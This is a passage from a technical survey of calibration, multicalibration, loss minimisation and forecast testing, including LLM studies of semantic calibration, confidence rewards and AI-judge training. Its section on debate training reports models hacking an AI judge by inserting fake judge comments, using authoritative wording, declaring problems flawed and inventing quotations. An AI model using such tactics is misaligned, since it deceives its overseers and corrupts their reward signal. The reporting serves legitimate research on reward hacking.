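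Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample with a single feature $x$. In half of the cases the outcome is "no" and $x$ is spread evenly between $-3$ and 1. In the other half it is "yes" and $x$ is spread evenly between $-1$ and 3. The true probability of "yes" is therefore 0 below $-1$, 1/2 between $-1$ and 1, and 1 above that. The best-fitting S-curve rises from about 0.19 at $x = -1$ to 0.81 at $x = 1$. Only half of the cases given a prediction of 75% turn out "yes". Flattening the curve in the middle would lower the loss, but logistic regression can only produce S-curves.

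Logistic regression does satisfy a weaker requirement, multiaccuracy, for any groups whose membership indicators are among its features. Adding a multiple of a feature to the weighted sum keeps the model in the family, so at the minimum no such change can lower the loss. The average of $(y - p(x))$ times each feature, including the group indicators, must therefore be exactly zero. The model need not be multicalibrated, because the family lacks the adjustments that depend on the prediction.

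### Networks large enough to contain their own repairs

A neural network can absorb such adjustments if it has room for them. It consists of nodes, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and, in the most common design, replaces negative results with zero. If a predictor has $n$ nodes and a checker's $D$ can be computed with $k$ nodes, the repaired predictor $p + \beta D$ needs only $n + k + 2$ nodes, including two for the clipping. Błasiok and colleagues turn this into a guarantee:

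1. Suppose a network has the lowest possible squared loss for its size $n$, yet some $k$-node checker has an advantage above 0.05.
2. The repaired network has $n + k + 2$ nodes and a loss lower by more than 0.0025.
3. The lowest possible loss therefore falls by more than 0.0025 between size $n$ and size $n + k + 2$.
4. The loss lies between 0 and 1, so along any sequence of sizes spaced $k + 2$ apart, this can happen at most 400 times. There are $k + 2$ such sequences, so there are at most $400(k+2)$ sizes at which step 1 is possible.

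For checkers with 1,000 nodes, that makes about 400,000 unlucky sizes. If a developer picks a size at random from the first 40 million, the chance of picking an unlucky one is at most 1%. At every other size, a network with the lowest possible loss is multicalibrated for all groups that a 1,000-node network can identify, meaning that no such checker has an advantage above 0.05. This holds however complex the truth is, even if the network's predictions are far from it.

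Penalising size avoids the unlucky sizes. If the trainer adds a penalty of $0.0025/(k+2)$ per node to the loss, the $k+2$ nodes needed for a repair add 0.0025 in total. Repairing the network using a checker with an advantage above 0.05 would lower the loss by more than that, so no such checker exists for a network that minimises the loss plus the penalty.

It is unclear whether neural networks have that many unlucky sizes. For a simpler family, predictors that may read only $n$ of the input bits, Błasiok and colleagues show that the bound is tight up to a constant factor. In their example, the outcome is the majority vote of many bits. A predictor that ignores $k$ of them always leaves some correlation between the outcome and the majority of the ignored bits, and a checker can read those bits.

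The theorem assumes that training, with unlimited data and computation, reaches nearly the lowest loss possible for a network of that size. Błasiok and colleagues call this highly unrealistic and warn against concluding that loss minimisation automatically produces fairness. For squares modulo $N$, the theorem applies to a network with the secret primes built into its weights. A real training run would stay near the constant prediction 1/2, too far from the minimum loss for the theorem to guarantee anything.

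In practice, the loss-gap argument is more useful as a statement about incentives. If an auditor finds a large group with wrong predictions, correcting those predictions also lowers the loss the developers are trying to minimise, so the developers have no reason to resist.

### From the next word to the next hundred

Language models are also trained by minimising a proper loss. Given the beginning of a text, the model assigns a probability to every next token (a word or part of a word), and training minimises the log loss on the token that follows. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, study what this implies about longer stretches of text. Their checkers are given the text so far and the next $k$ tokens, and try to distinguish tokens from the training texts from tokens generated by the model. This is outcome indistinguishability where the outcome,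 the next $k$ tokens, has a huge number of possible values and the checkers aren't given the model's probabilities.

The proof again converts a checker's advantage into a reduction in loss. Suppose the checker accepts the model's $k$-token continuations more often than real ones, by a margin of $a$. Multiplying the probability of every continuation it accepts by $e^{-a}$, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, lowers the average loss per token by at least $a^2/(4k)$. The bound is divided by $k$ because stretches of $k$ tokens overlap, and the model can reweight only those that don't. When $a = 0.1$ and $k = 100$, the guaranteed reduction is 0.000025 per token, so training has to come extremely close to the minimum loss before it rules out such a checker.

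Cao and Vempala apply this to recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and update a fixed amount of memory. Most current language models are transformers instead. The trainer picks a size at random from a large range, minimises the loss at that size and at the next one up, and keeps the smaller model if the larger one improves the loss by less than $\varepsilon^2/(4k)$. With probability at least 0.9, the first two sizes meet this condition. No recurrent network within chosen limits on size and running time then has an advantage above $\varepsilon$ against the model, however long the documents are. As with the theorem on neural networks, this guarantee holds only if the trainer finds the minimum.

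The model's size grows only polynomially in $k$, $1/\varepsilon$ and the size of the checkers, but the bound on its running time is exponential in $k$. To adjust the probability of the first token correctly, the model has to account for every possible sequence of the next $k$ tokens. For $k = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound exceeds $10^{300{,}000}$ steps, ignoring the constant in the exponent.

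An example from Cao and Vempala shows that the computation a model needs can't always be small. Each training text in the example gives the product of two large random primes, followed by the primes themselves. Such texts are easy to write by picking the primes first and multiplying them. But a model that works from left to right has to factor the product, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. A checker only has to multiply the model's two numbers to see whether they are right.

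On the yes-or-no question about squares, a predictor that knew nothing could pass by answering 1/2. But when a model must write out the factors, guesses are almost always wrong, so the checker has an advantage close to 1 against any efficient model, provided that factoring is hard. Weak judges can thus refute much more when answers are long enough to verify. However, a model that wrote "I cannot factor this number" would also fail, because the training texts contain no such admissions. A standard that compares a model with its training texts can therefore penalise a sincere admission of ignorance. It can also reward falsehood, because a model passes by repeating the mistakes in those texts as often as people made them.

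### Confidence in what an answer means

A language model that is calibrated about the next token might still be badly calibrated about its answers, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" begin with different tokens but mean the same thing. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measure a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer. They ask the model the same question many times, use a second language model to reduce each reply to a short answer, and take the most common answer's share of the replies as the model's confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, the most common answer is right for 70% of the questions where its share is 70%.

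The tests covered models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step before answering. Models further trained to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated in any style of answer.

The loss-gap argument explains this pattern. Suppose a base model gives its most common answer with 70% probability on some set of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of all phrasings of that answer would reduce the log loss, so training should already have done it. But the model generates its words one at a time, so to make this correction it must predict, before its first word, how often it will end up giving that answer. A base model can plausibly do this when it answers directly, but often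 can't when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning. Later training that doesn't minimise a proper loss also removes the pressure that kept the model calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of the corresponding kind would reduce its loss. They assume, but don't prove, that training leaves no such adjustment that is easy to learn, and they support this with proofs of weaker claims and with the experiments. The model only has to predict its own answers, not which answer is right.

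The results are separate for each dataset, so they show calibration within four large groups of questions, which is stronger than calibration on average. This is still much weaker than multicalibration over every group that a small network can identify.

### Adding a penalty for misplaced confidence

Developers now train many language models to reason by rewarding correct final answers. A model gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a justified answer. Nothing in the reward depends on how confident the model claims to be. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ along with its answer, and subtract a squared penalty:

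$$\text{reward} = c - (q - c)^2, \qquad c = 1 \text{ if the answer is right, } 0 \text{ if it is wrong.}$$

If the answer is right with probability $r$, the expected reward is highest at $q = r$, where it equals $r - r(1-r) = r^2$. Since $r^2$ increases with $r$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some proper losses fail here. With the log loss as the penalty, an answer that has an even chance of being right scores at most $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average. The model could score 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. This scores higher whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. The squared penalty avoids the problem because it never exceeds 1.

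Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often lacked information it needed. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. They didn't train directly on this error, which a predictor can sometimes lower by misreporting its confidence. They also tested on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

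| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Squared penalty | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| the same, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| reward with the squared penalty | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The second row shows the scores a model would get by claiming 100% confidence in every answer. It would be wrong 37% of the time, so its average penalty and its calibration error would both be 0.37. The squared penalty nearly eliminates the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. In a similar experiment on mathematics, it reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

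The base model's error of 0.53 is consistent with the good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found in base models. They measured how often a model gives each answer, whereas Damani and colleagues asked the model to state a number. The model generates that number as text, and predicting text well doesn't ensure that the number matches how often the model gives each answer.

The third row shows the results of a repair after training, in which a second model of the same size learned from past outcomes to predict whether the first model's answers were right. This worked well on HotpotQA but much less well elsewhere, with an error of 0.24. The model trained with the squared penalty did only slightly better there, and its error of 0.21 is still large. A proper loss encourages calibration on the training questions but doesn't guarantee it on others.

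### Is repair within groups worth the data?

All of these numbers are averages over whole datasets, so opposite errors in different groups could cancel out. There is less evidence on multicalibration error. In 2023, Błasiok and colleagues knew of no experiments that measured it in large networks trained on massive datasets.

*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which, on some benchmark tasks and collections of groups, adjusting models for ordinary calibration gave better multicalibration than setting data aside for a multicalibration repair. One of the ordinary calibration methods was isotonic regression, which replaces the predictions with a rising step function fitted to the observed frequencies.

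The loss-gap argument suggests why this can happen. Data held back for repairs could have been used in the original training to lower the loss and remove errors in many groups at once. The repair methods also have to round predictions to a grid at every step, which *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* describes as one reason they are hard to use. Repair may still be useful, but a developer should compare the repaired model with one trained on all the data, in the groups that matter.

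### When a verdict replaces the outcome

All of these methods need outcomes. Many tasks have none, or none that a computer can check, so developers have a judge, usually another language model, score the model's work instead. The loss-gap argument still applies, but it guarantees something different because the judge's verdict replaces the outcome.

Suppose the judge in the example of squares modulo $N$ believes that 90% of the odd numbers are squares, when half of them are. A predictor can report 0.5 or 0.9 for these numbers, and we can score its reports against the outcomes or against the judge's verdicts:

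| Report | Squared loss against outcomes | Squared loss against the judge's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

A predictor trained on outcomes learns to predict 0.5, while one trained on the judge's verdicts learns to predict 0.9. The second predictor has to learn the judge's mistakes along with everything else that affects the verdicts. It is perfectly calibrated as a forecast of the judge, and a checker that compares it with the judge's past verdicts would find nothing wrong.

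A judge who reads the model's argument can also be swayed by its wording, whereas the wording of a forecast doesn't affect whether a patient survives. The model can therefore raise its reward by solving the problem better or by making a wrong solution more convincing. The second is an example of reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in its reward instead of doing the intended task.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in a well-known American mathematics competition. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that solved about 67% of the problems on its own and didn't change during training. The model being trained started slightly below this level and soon passed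 it. The judge read each solution, but not the model's private reasoning, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes. Except in one comparison run, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure what happened.

With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became less correlated with the truth. The model learned to insert fake comments attributed to the judge or an opponent. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions after 30% of training, and in almost all of them after 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

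The model's ability to fool the judge also generalised to new problems better than its ability to solve them. When the model was trained on an answer key, its reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones. This gap was smaller when the judge's votes were the reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the question. A few exploitable problems in the training data might therefore be enough to teach a model to fool the judge on many others.

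### Adding an opponent

In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic, which reads the solution and writes a short critique. The judge reads both, and the critic's reward is the share of votes against the solution. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer, and accuracy on new problems stayed near its peak instead of falling.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
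|---|---|
| judge alone | 72.6% |
| judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The two-percentage-point difference rests on three runs with the judge alone, four with debate and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy didn't collapse. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so doesn't know when to stop training.

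The critic's role is similar to the search step in the repair loop. A model can learn which errors a fixed judge misses, as it could with a fixed checker, but a critic that trains alongside the model keeps looking for errors in its current solutions. In preliminary runs, adding a critic that didn't learn worked no better than using the judge alone. However, a trainer using the repair loop can measure a new checker's advantage on fresh outcomes and discard the checker if the error isn't real, whereas in debate only the judge's opinion decides whether the critic was right.

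The critic exploited this. Without a limit on the length of its critiques, it won almost every debate by being verbose. Accuracy collapsed, according to a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton with the same title as the paper. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented the collapse, but they also keep a critic from explaining subtle errors. Even with the limits, critics used bold text, capital letters and claims of "catastrophic" flaws. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads to hacking the judge by default, unless the rules restrict the players. They contrast their results with concurrent experiments by Wells and colleagues on an easier dataset, in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

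Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable because, after training, developers would keep only the first solution and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible, whether or not it is just. Some of the results support their argument. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to under 50 words. The critic then often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge accepted them. Accuracy still stayed higher than without a critic, and when the model could answer the critique, accuracy nearly matched the level reached with the stronger judge.

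Instructions to be honest or dishonest had little lasting effect. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic learned to attack them anyway because attacking earned more votes. When the prompt told the model to give wrong answers, accuracy still recovered during training to about its usual peak. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than a goal acquired in training.

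In a further experiment, they rewarded the critic based on the right answers. It learned reasonably well when its task was to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, but improved only slowly when its task was to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or its votes may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from.

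## Auditing a finished predictor, and whether passing shows knowledge

None of the training methods guarantees in practice that a predictor will pass its checkers' tests. The repair loop may stop because its search was too weak, and loss minimisation may end far from the minimum. But an auditor who has cases with known outcomes can test the finished predictor directly, however it was trained.

### Measuring every advantage

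The auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Fix the class of checkers $\mathcal{A}$ before looking at any outcomes.
2. Collect $n$ fresh records that played no part in training and come from the same process as future cases.
3. For every checker, average $(y - p(x))\,D(x)$ over the records, where $D(x) = A(x,1) - A(x,0)$ as before. The absolute value of this average is the measured advantage.
4. Compare the largest measured advantage with a threshold that allows for chance and for the number of checkers.

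The auditor that Dwork and colleagues describe tosses coins weighted by the predictions and compares acceptance rates. The average in step 3 makes the same comparison without the added randomness of the tosses.

Without step 1, an auditor could refute even a correct predictor. Suppose the outcomes are fair coin tosses and the predictor correctly answers 1/2. After seeing the records, the auditor writes a checker that accepts only the recorded pairs of case and outcome. Its measured advantage is 0.5 on those records, but its advantage on new cases is zero.

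Without the correction in step 4, a class of a million checkers, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, would raise about 10,000 false alarms even against $p^*$.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives the number of records needed. Each term in step 3 lies between $-1$ and 1, so the average of $n$ independent terms is off by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. Adding up this probability over all the checkers gives at most $2|\mathcal{A}|e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. To keep the total below $\delta$, the auditor needs

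$$n \ge \frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\delta = 0.01$, this gives:

| Number of checkers | Records for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | Records for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,200 | 106,000 |
| 1 million | 15,300 | 382,000 |
| 1 trillion | 26,300 | 659,000 |

Adding checkers requires few extra records, but greater precision requires many more. Here $\varepsilon$ is the precision of the measurement, so an auditor who measures a largest advantage of 0.03 to within 0.05 knows only that the true largest advantage is below 0.08. To certify that no advantage exceeds 0.05, the auditor could measure to within 0.025 and pass the predictor if no measured advantage exceeds 0.025. This takes about 61,200 records for a million checkers. The true $p^*$ passes this audit with probability at least 99%.

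Auditing even an enormous class takes only a moderate amount of data. A circuit of 1,000 gates that reads a case of 100 bits can be wired in roughly $e^{15{,}100}$ ways, and by the formula, about 12 million records are enough to measure all of them to within 0.05. Computing time would limit the auditor long before data did, because searching the class is the same hard problem that limits training.

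### What small groups can hide

A group's errors count towards an advantage only in proportion to the group's size. Suppose 4% of patients always survive, and the predictor gives each of them a survival probability of 0. The advantage is only 0.04, so the predictor passes at a tolerance of 0.05. A predictor can be wholly wrong about any group that makes up less than the tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the cases and still pass. In the self-driving example from Hu and colleagues, a classifier with an error rate of 1% may make all its errors on large obstructions, if these appear in less than 1% of images.

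Lowering the tolerance for the whole audit is one remedy, but it requires a lot of data. To catch an average error of 0.2 in a group with 1% of the cases, the auditor has to detect an advantage of 0.002, which takes 9.6 million records for a million checkers. Computing the average error inside the group, from the group's records alone, takes far fewer. By the same inequality, the auditor then needs $38.2/0.2^2$, or about 960 records from the group. A random sample of 96,000 records, a hundredth of the previous figure, contains about that many, and an auditor who can sample the group directly needs only the 960.

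This works only for groups that somebody thought to list. For very rare groups, the auditor also has to seek out members, because a group with 0.1% of the cases contributes about 15 records to a sample of 15,300.

### Using the same records twice

Records that the developer trained on may be useless for an audit. In the extreme case, the predictor stores the audit records and returns the recorded outcome for each of those cases. Then $y - p(x)$ is zero on every record, and so is every measured advantage, however large the class is and however bad the predictions are elsewhere.

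Reusing secret records does less damage, and the amount depends on what the auditor reveals. Suppose the developer may submit up to 100 versions of a predictor, stopping at the first pass, and the auditor replies only "pass" or "fail". The developer submits a new version only after hearing "fail", so any strategy amounts to a list of 100 predictors fixed in advance. The inequality must therefore cover 100 times as many pairs of predictor and checker, which raises the requirement at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ from 15,300 records to about 19,000.

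If the auditor also names the checker that exposed each failure, there are a million possible replies, so the number of predictors the developer might submit next grows a millionfold with every round. Each round then requires about 11,000 more records, not many fewer than a fresh audit would need. Developers need this kind of feedback to repair a predictor, so an auditor who gives it should plan to collect new outcomes regularly.

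### How an ignorant forecaster passes

Passing even a careful audit doesn't show that a predictor knows anything about the process it predicts. Statisticians and economists have studied this problem for forecasters who make a prediction every day and then see the outcome. Foster and Vohra's randomised forecaster is calibrated on every sequence of outcomes without any knowledge of the process that generates them, so calibration can't distinguish an expert from someone who games the test.

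Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that replacing calibration with a better test does not prevent a forecaster from passing without knowledge. Suppose a test reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days and passes truthful forecasts with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, whatever process generates the outcomes. Then some randomised forecasting method passes the test with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ on every sequence of outcomes, without any knowledge of the process.

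In the single-day case, suppose a test passes truthful forecasts at least 90% of the time. It must accept a forecast of 1/2 whether or not it rains. If it rejected 1/2 after either outcome, it would fail a truthful forecaster at least half the time when the chance of rain really is 1/2. An ignorant forecaster can therefore pass by saying 1/2.

When there are many days to forecast, the proof treats the test as a game. The forecaster chooses a method, an opponent called Nature chooses a process, and the forecaster wins if the forecasts pass the test.

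1. Suppose first that Nature has to reveal its strategy. Nature may randomise, for example by tossing a coin to choose between a wet climate and a dry one. But a random choice between two processes is itself a process, with a definite chance of rain each day given the weather so far.
2. The forecaster works out these chances and reports them. The forecasts are then truthful, so they pass with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$.
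3. By the minimax theorem, going second gives no advantage in a game of this kind when both sides can randomise. So the forecaster also has a randomised strategy that does as well, or comes as close as we like, without knowing what Nature chose.
4. That strategy works against every process, including one that fixes the whole sequence of outcomes in advance.

The argument proves that the strategy exists without showing how to compute it. (For the tests that defensive forecasting covers, that method supplies one.)

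More data alone doesn't solve the problem. Shmaya proved in 2008 that, under a mild technical condition, an ignorant forecaster can pass any test based only on the outcomes and the forecasts actually made, even if the test uses an infinite sequence of them. A test can do better if it also uses what the forecaster would have predicted after outcomes that never happened. Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni constructed such a test in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), which requires the forecaster to announce a complete theory at the start. Adding these hypothetical predictions resembles the step from sample access to oracle access.

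### When gaming the test would require factoring

Sandroni's theorem places no limit on the forecaster's computing power. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, showed that this matters, using a test in which the outcomes spell out a number $m$ in binary, followed by a list of possible prime factors. The test fails a forecaster only if both of these hold:

- The list is the correct factorisation of $m$.
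- Once $m$ had appeared, the forecasts gave that list a total probability below $\varepsilon$.

Truthful forecasts rarely fail, because if the correct list really has a probability below $\varepsilon$ after $m$ appears, it follows $m$ less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time.

Now suppose an ignorant forecaster could pass on every sequence, and we want to factor some number. We give the forecaster the number's digits as the first outcomes, then draw each further digit at random according to the forecasts. Since the forecaster must give the correct list of factors a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, the right factors come up within about $1/\varepsilon$ attempts, or 100 if $\varepsilon = 0.01$. We can confirm them by multiplying. So anyone who can pass this test on every sequence without knowledge can also factor, while the test runs in time proportional to the length of the sequence.

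To conclude that nobody can game the test, we must assume that the forecaster runs in polynomial time and that no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomised one, can factor every number. We must also assume that Nature can produce sequences that contain the answers. Fortnow and Vohra note that this need not take much computation, because Nature can announce a product of two large random primes and then the primes, as in Cao and Vempala's training texts. In that version, we must assume that such products are hard to factor on average.

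A further test replaces factoring with an interactive proof, in which a powerful prover convinces a weak verifier by answering its random questions. To game this test, a forecaster must solve PSPACE-hard problems, so the test needs only the weaker assumption that BPP ≠ PSPACE. Another result needs no unproved assumption. For every limit on the forecaster's running time, there is a somewhat slower test and a fixed sequence of outcomes on which every forecaster within the limit eventually fails.

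These results restore only some tests, and calibration is not one of them, since efficient forecasters can pass it without any knowledge. When Nature picks random primes, a forecaster who knows exactly how the outcomes arise but can't factor also fails, because the truthful forecast of the factors is near certainty and this forecaster can't compute it. The test therefore separates forecasters by computing power as much as by knowledge. *Can theories be tested*, a later cryptographic study by Chung, Lui and Pass, defines several versions of the requirement that informed forecasters pass and several of the requirement that uninformed ones fail.

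### Tests and distinguishers

Dwork and colleagues point out that the checkers in outcome indistinguishability, which they call distinguishers, are not tests in this sense. A forecaster wants to pass a test, and the test must pass truthful forecasts whatever the truth is, but a distinguisher's output does not mean that a forecast has passed or failed.

In one of their examples, a distinguisher estimates how often "yes" occurs in two groups and rejects with probability equal to the difference. If the true rates are 0.8 and 0.3, it rejects real outcomes about half the time. It almost never rejects outcomes drawn from a predictor that gives everybody 0.55. Such a low rejection rate would be an excellent result on a test, but outcome indistinguishability requires the two rejection rates to be close. They differ by about 0.5, so the predictor fails. Sandroni's forecaster only has to do as well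 as the truthful forecaster who fares worst on the test, whereas an outcome indistinguishable predictor has to match the process that produces the outcomes.

The objection still applies to multicalibration despite this distinction. Checkers that receive the prediction for the current case reduce to a collection of calibration tests, which online forecasters can pass on any sequence.

### When cases come from a fixed distribution

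An audit differs from daily forecasting because the developer has to finish the predictor before the auditor reveals any outcomes. Suppose the repayment rate among some applicants is either 0.1 or 0.9, and nobody knows which. A daily forecaster can start at 0.5 and adjust after a few outcomes, but a finished predictor must give these applicants one fixed prediction. A prediction of 0.5 fails at either rate, and a prediction of 0.9 fails if the rate is 0.1.

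The minimax argument fails here because it needs a truthful answer to every mixture of processes. If a coin toss sets the true rate to 0.1 or 0.9, the early outcomes carry information about the later ones, so a truthful forecaster would have to update, which a frozen prediction can't do. Randomising doesn't help an ignorant predictor either. If the true rate could be any of 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, no single number is within 0.04 of two of them. So however the predictor randomises, for at least one of these ten rates its guess has at most a 10% chance of being that close.

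Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, show that freezing the predictions makes the difference. They consider exchangeable processes, in which the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. Every such process is equivalent to drawing an unknown bias once and then tossing a coin with that bias forever. Even if everyone knows the process is exchangeable, a forecaster who may update can pass any finite test that truthful forecasts pass.

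In that setting, though, an ignorant forecaster can become informed. Someone who has seen $k$ "yes" outcomes in $n$ rounds can predict $(k+1)/(n+2)$, and after 1,000 rounds the prediction is usually within 0.02 of the true rate. Passing does not show that the forecaster knew the rate at the start, but that may not matter to someone relying on tomorrow's forecast. The objection is much more serious when outcomes can follow any pattern. Sandroni and Shmaya note that an ignorant forecaster can still pass in that case, even though no forecaster can learn to predict every such process.

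A frozen predictor that passes an audit on fresh outcomes carries information about the process, because it matches the averages that the checkers compute and could not have learned them from the audit. How much information it carries depends on the checkers. A predictor can pass a plain calibration check by knowing only the overall rate of "yes" outcomes, and for squares modulo $N$, a constant prediction of 1/2 passes every checker that doesn't have the prime factors of $N$. The older objection applies again if the developer lets the predictor keep learning from the audit's outcomes, or if the world changes so that the next cases are unlike the audited ones. Computing power also still matters in this setting, since products of random primes can serve as cases from a fixed distribution.

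### Scores that reward misreporting

If an auditor publishes a score instead of a verdict, developers have a reason to lower it. A calibration measure is truthful if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected score. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) found that commonly used measures are far from truthful in daily forecasting.

Their example divides the days into blocks of three. It rains on the first day of each block with probability 1/2, never on the second and always on the third, and the forecaster knows this. A truthful forecaster says 0.5, 0 and 1. A strategic forecaster also says 0.5 on the first day. If it rains, they say 0.5 again on the second day, when it is sure to be dry. If it stays dry, they save the extra 0.5 for the third day, when it is sure to rain. On the remaining day they tell the truth. Over 100 blocks,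 the results are:

| | Truthful | Strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a forecast of 0.5 | 100 | 200 |
| Rainy days among them | 50, give or take about 4 | exactly 100 |
| Calibration error per day | about 0.013 | 0 |
| Squared loss per day | 0.083 | 0.167 |

The strategic forecaster gets a perfect calibration score by lying about a day whose weather is certain, but the lie doubles its squared loss. Squared loss is truthful, but it doesn't measure calibration, because even a perfect forecaster of fair coin tosses never gets below 0.25.

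Haghtalab and colleagues reduce the incentive to forecast untruthfully by scoring only a random half of the days. The forecaster doesn't know which past errors will count, so it gains much less by cancelling them. Truthful forecasts score within a constant factor of the best possible.

Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, prove that no measure for daily forecasting can be exactly truthful if it also reliably distinguishes calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones. Suppose each of ten days has a 50% chance of rain, independently of the others, and rain is certain on the ten days after that. With probability 1/1,024, the first ten days are all dry. The truthful record then contains ten forecasts of 0.5 with no rain, which looks badly miscalibrated. A forecaster who keeps saying 0.5 through the rainy days has ten wet days out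 of twenty and looks perfectly calibrated. Any measure that ignores the order of the days and gives calibrated records better scores will, for long enough sequences, reward this lie. Gokul and colleagues extend the argument to measures that take order into account.

Such histories are so rare that the incentive can be made extremely small. Gokul and colleagues subtract an allowance for sampling error from an existing measure and add a small multiple of the squared loss. Truthful forecasts then score within some factor of the optimum, and that factor approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the number of days grows.

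In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025), Qiao and Zhao show that U-calibration, a measure designed to protect people who act on forecasts, gives forecasters a reason to lie in a different way, by exaggerating their uncertainty.

A frozen predictor can't react to past outcomes, but misreporting can still lower its measured error. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider patients whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. The standard calibration error groups cases by their exact prediction. A truthful predictor gives every patient a different number, so each group contains one patient, whose outcome (0 or 1) is at least 1/3 away from the prediction. With 10,000 patients, the truthful predictor has an average error of about 0.48, while one that predicts 0.5 for every patient has an error of about 0.004.

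Sorting predictions into bins helps, but the usual formula still favours predictors that use fewer bins. To see why, take the squared total error in a bin $B$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{i \in B} (p(x_i) - y_i)\Big)^2\Big] = \Big(\sum_{i \in B} (p(x_i) - p^*(x_i))\Big)^2 + \sum_{i \in B} p^*(x_i)\,(1 - p^*(x_i)).$$

The last term is chance, and its sum over the bins doesn't depend on the predictions. But the usual measure first divides each bin's result by the number of cases in it, so chance counts about as much in each bin as it would in a single bin containing everyone. Hartline and colleagues leave out this division. Their measure splits the predictions into two bins at a point between 0 and 1, squares the total error in each, adds the squares, divides by the square of the total number of cases, and averages the result over all split points. The chance term is then the same for every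 predictor, so the truth minimises the expected score.

Suppose 1,000 cases come from a population in which half have a true probability of 0.4 and half 0.6. With separate bins for the two values, the usual squared measure, where lower is better, gives a truthful predictor an expected score of 0.00048 and a predictor that always predicts 0.5 a score of 0.00025. The new measure gives them 0.00024 and 0.00025. The truthful predictor now scores better, but only slightly, because the constant predictor is also calibrated and a calibration measure therefore penalizes it little.

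An audit with a pass mark avoids most of this problem. If the auditor sets the threshold so that $p^*$ passes with probability 99%, no misreport can raise the chance of passing by more than one percentage point. But a pass mark does not reward a predictor for being more informative than the checkers require, so the auditor could publish the predictor's squared loss on the same records alongside the verdict.

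## Acting on the predictions: what a limited judge is guaranteed

Suppose a judge has to accept or reject answers that they can't verify. The payoff is 1 for accepting a correct answer, $-3$ for accepting a wrong one, and 0 for rejecting. A predictor gives each answer a probability $p$ of being correct. If the judge treats $p$ as the true probability, accepting has an expected payoff of $p - 3(1 - p) = 4p - 3$, so the judge accepts when $p$ is 0.75 or higher.

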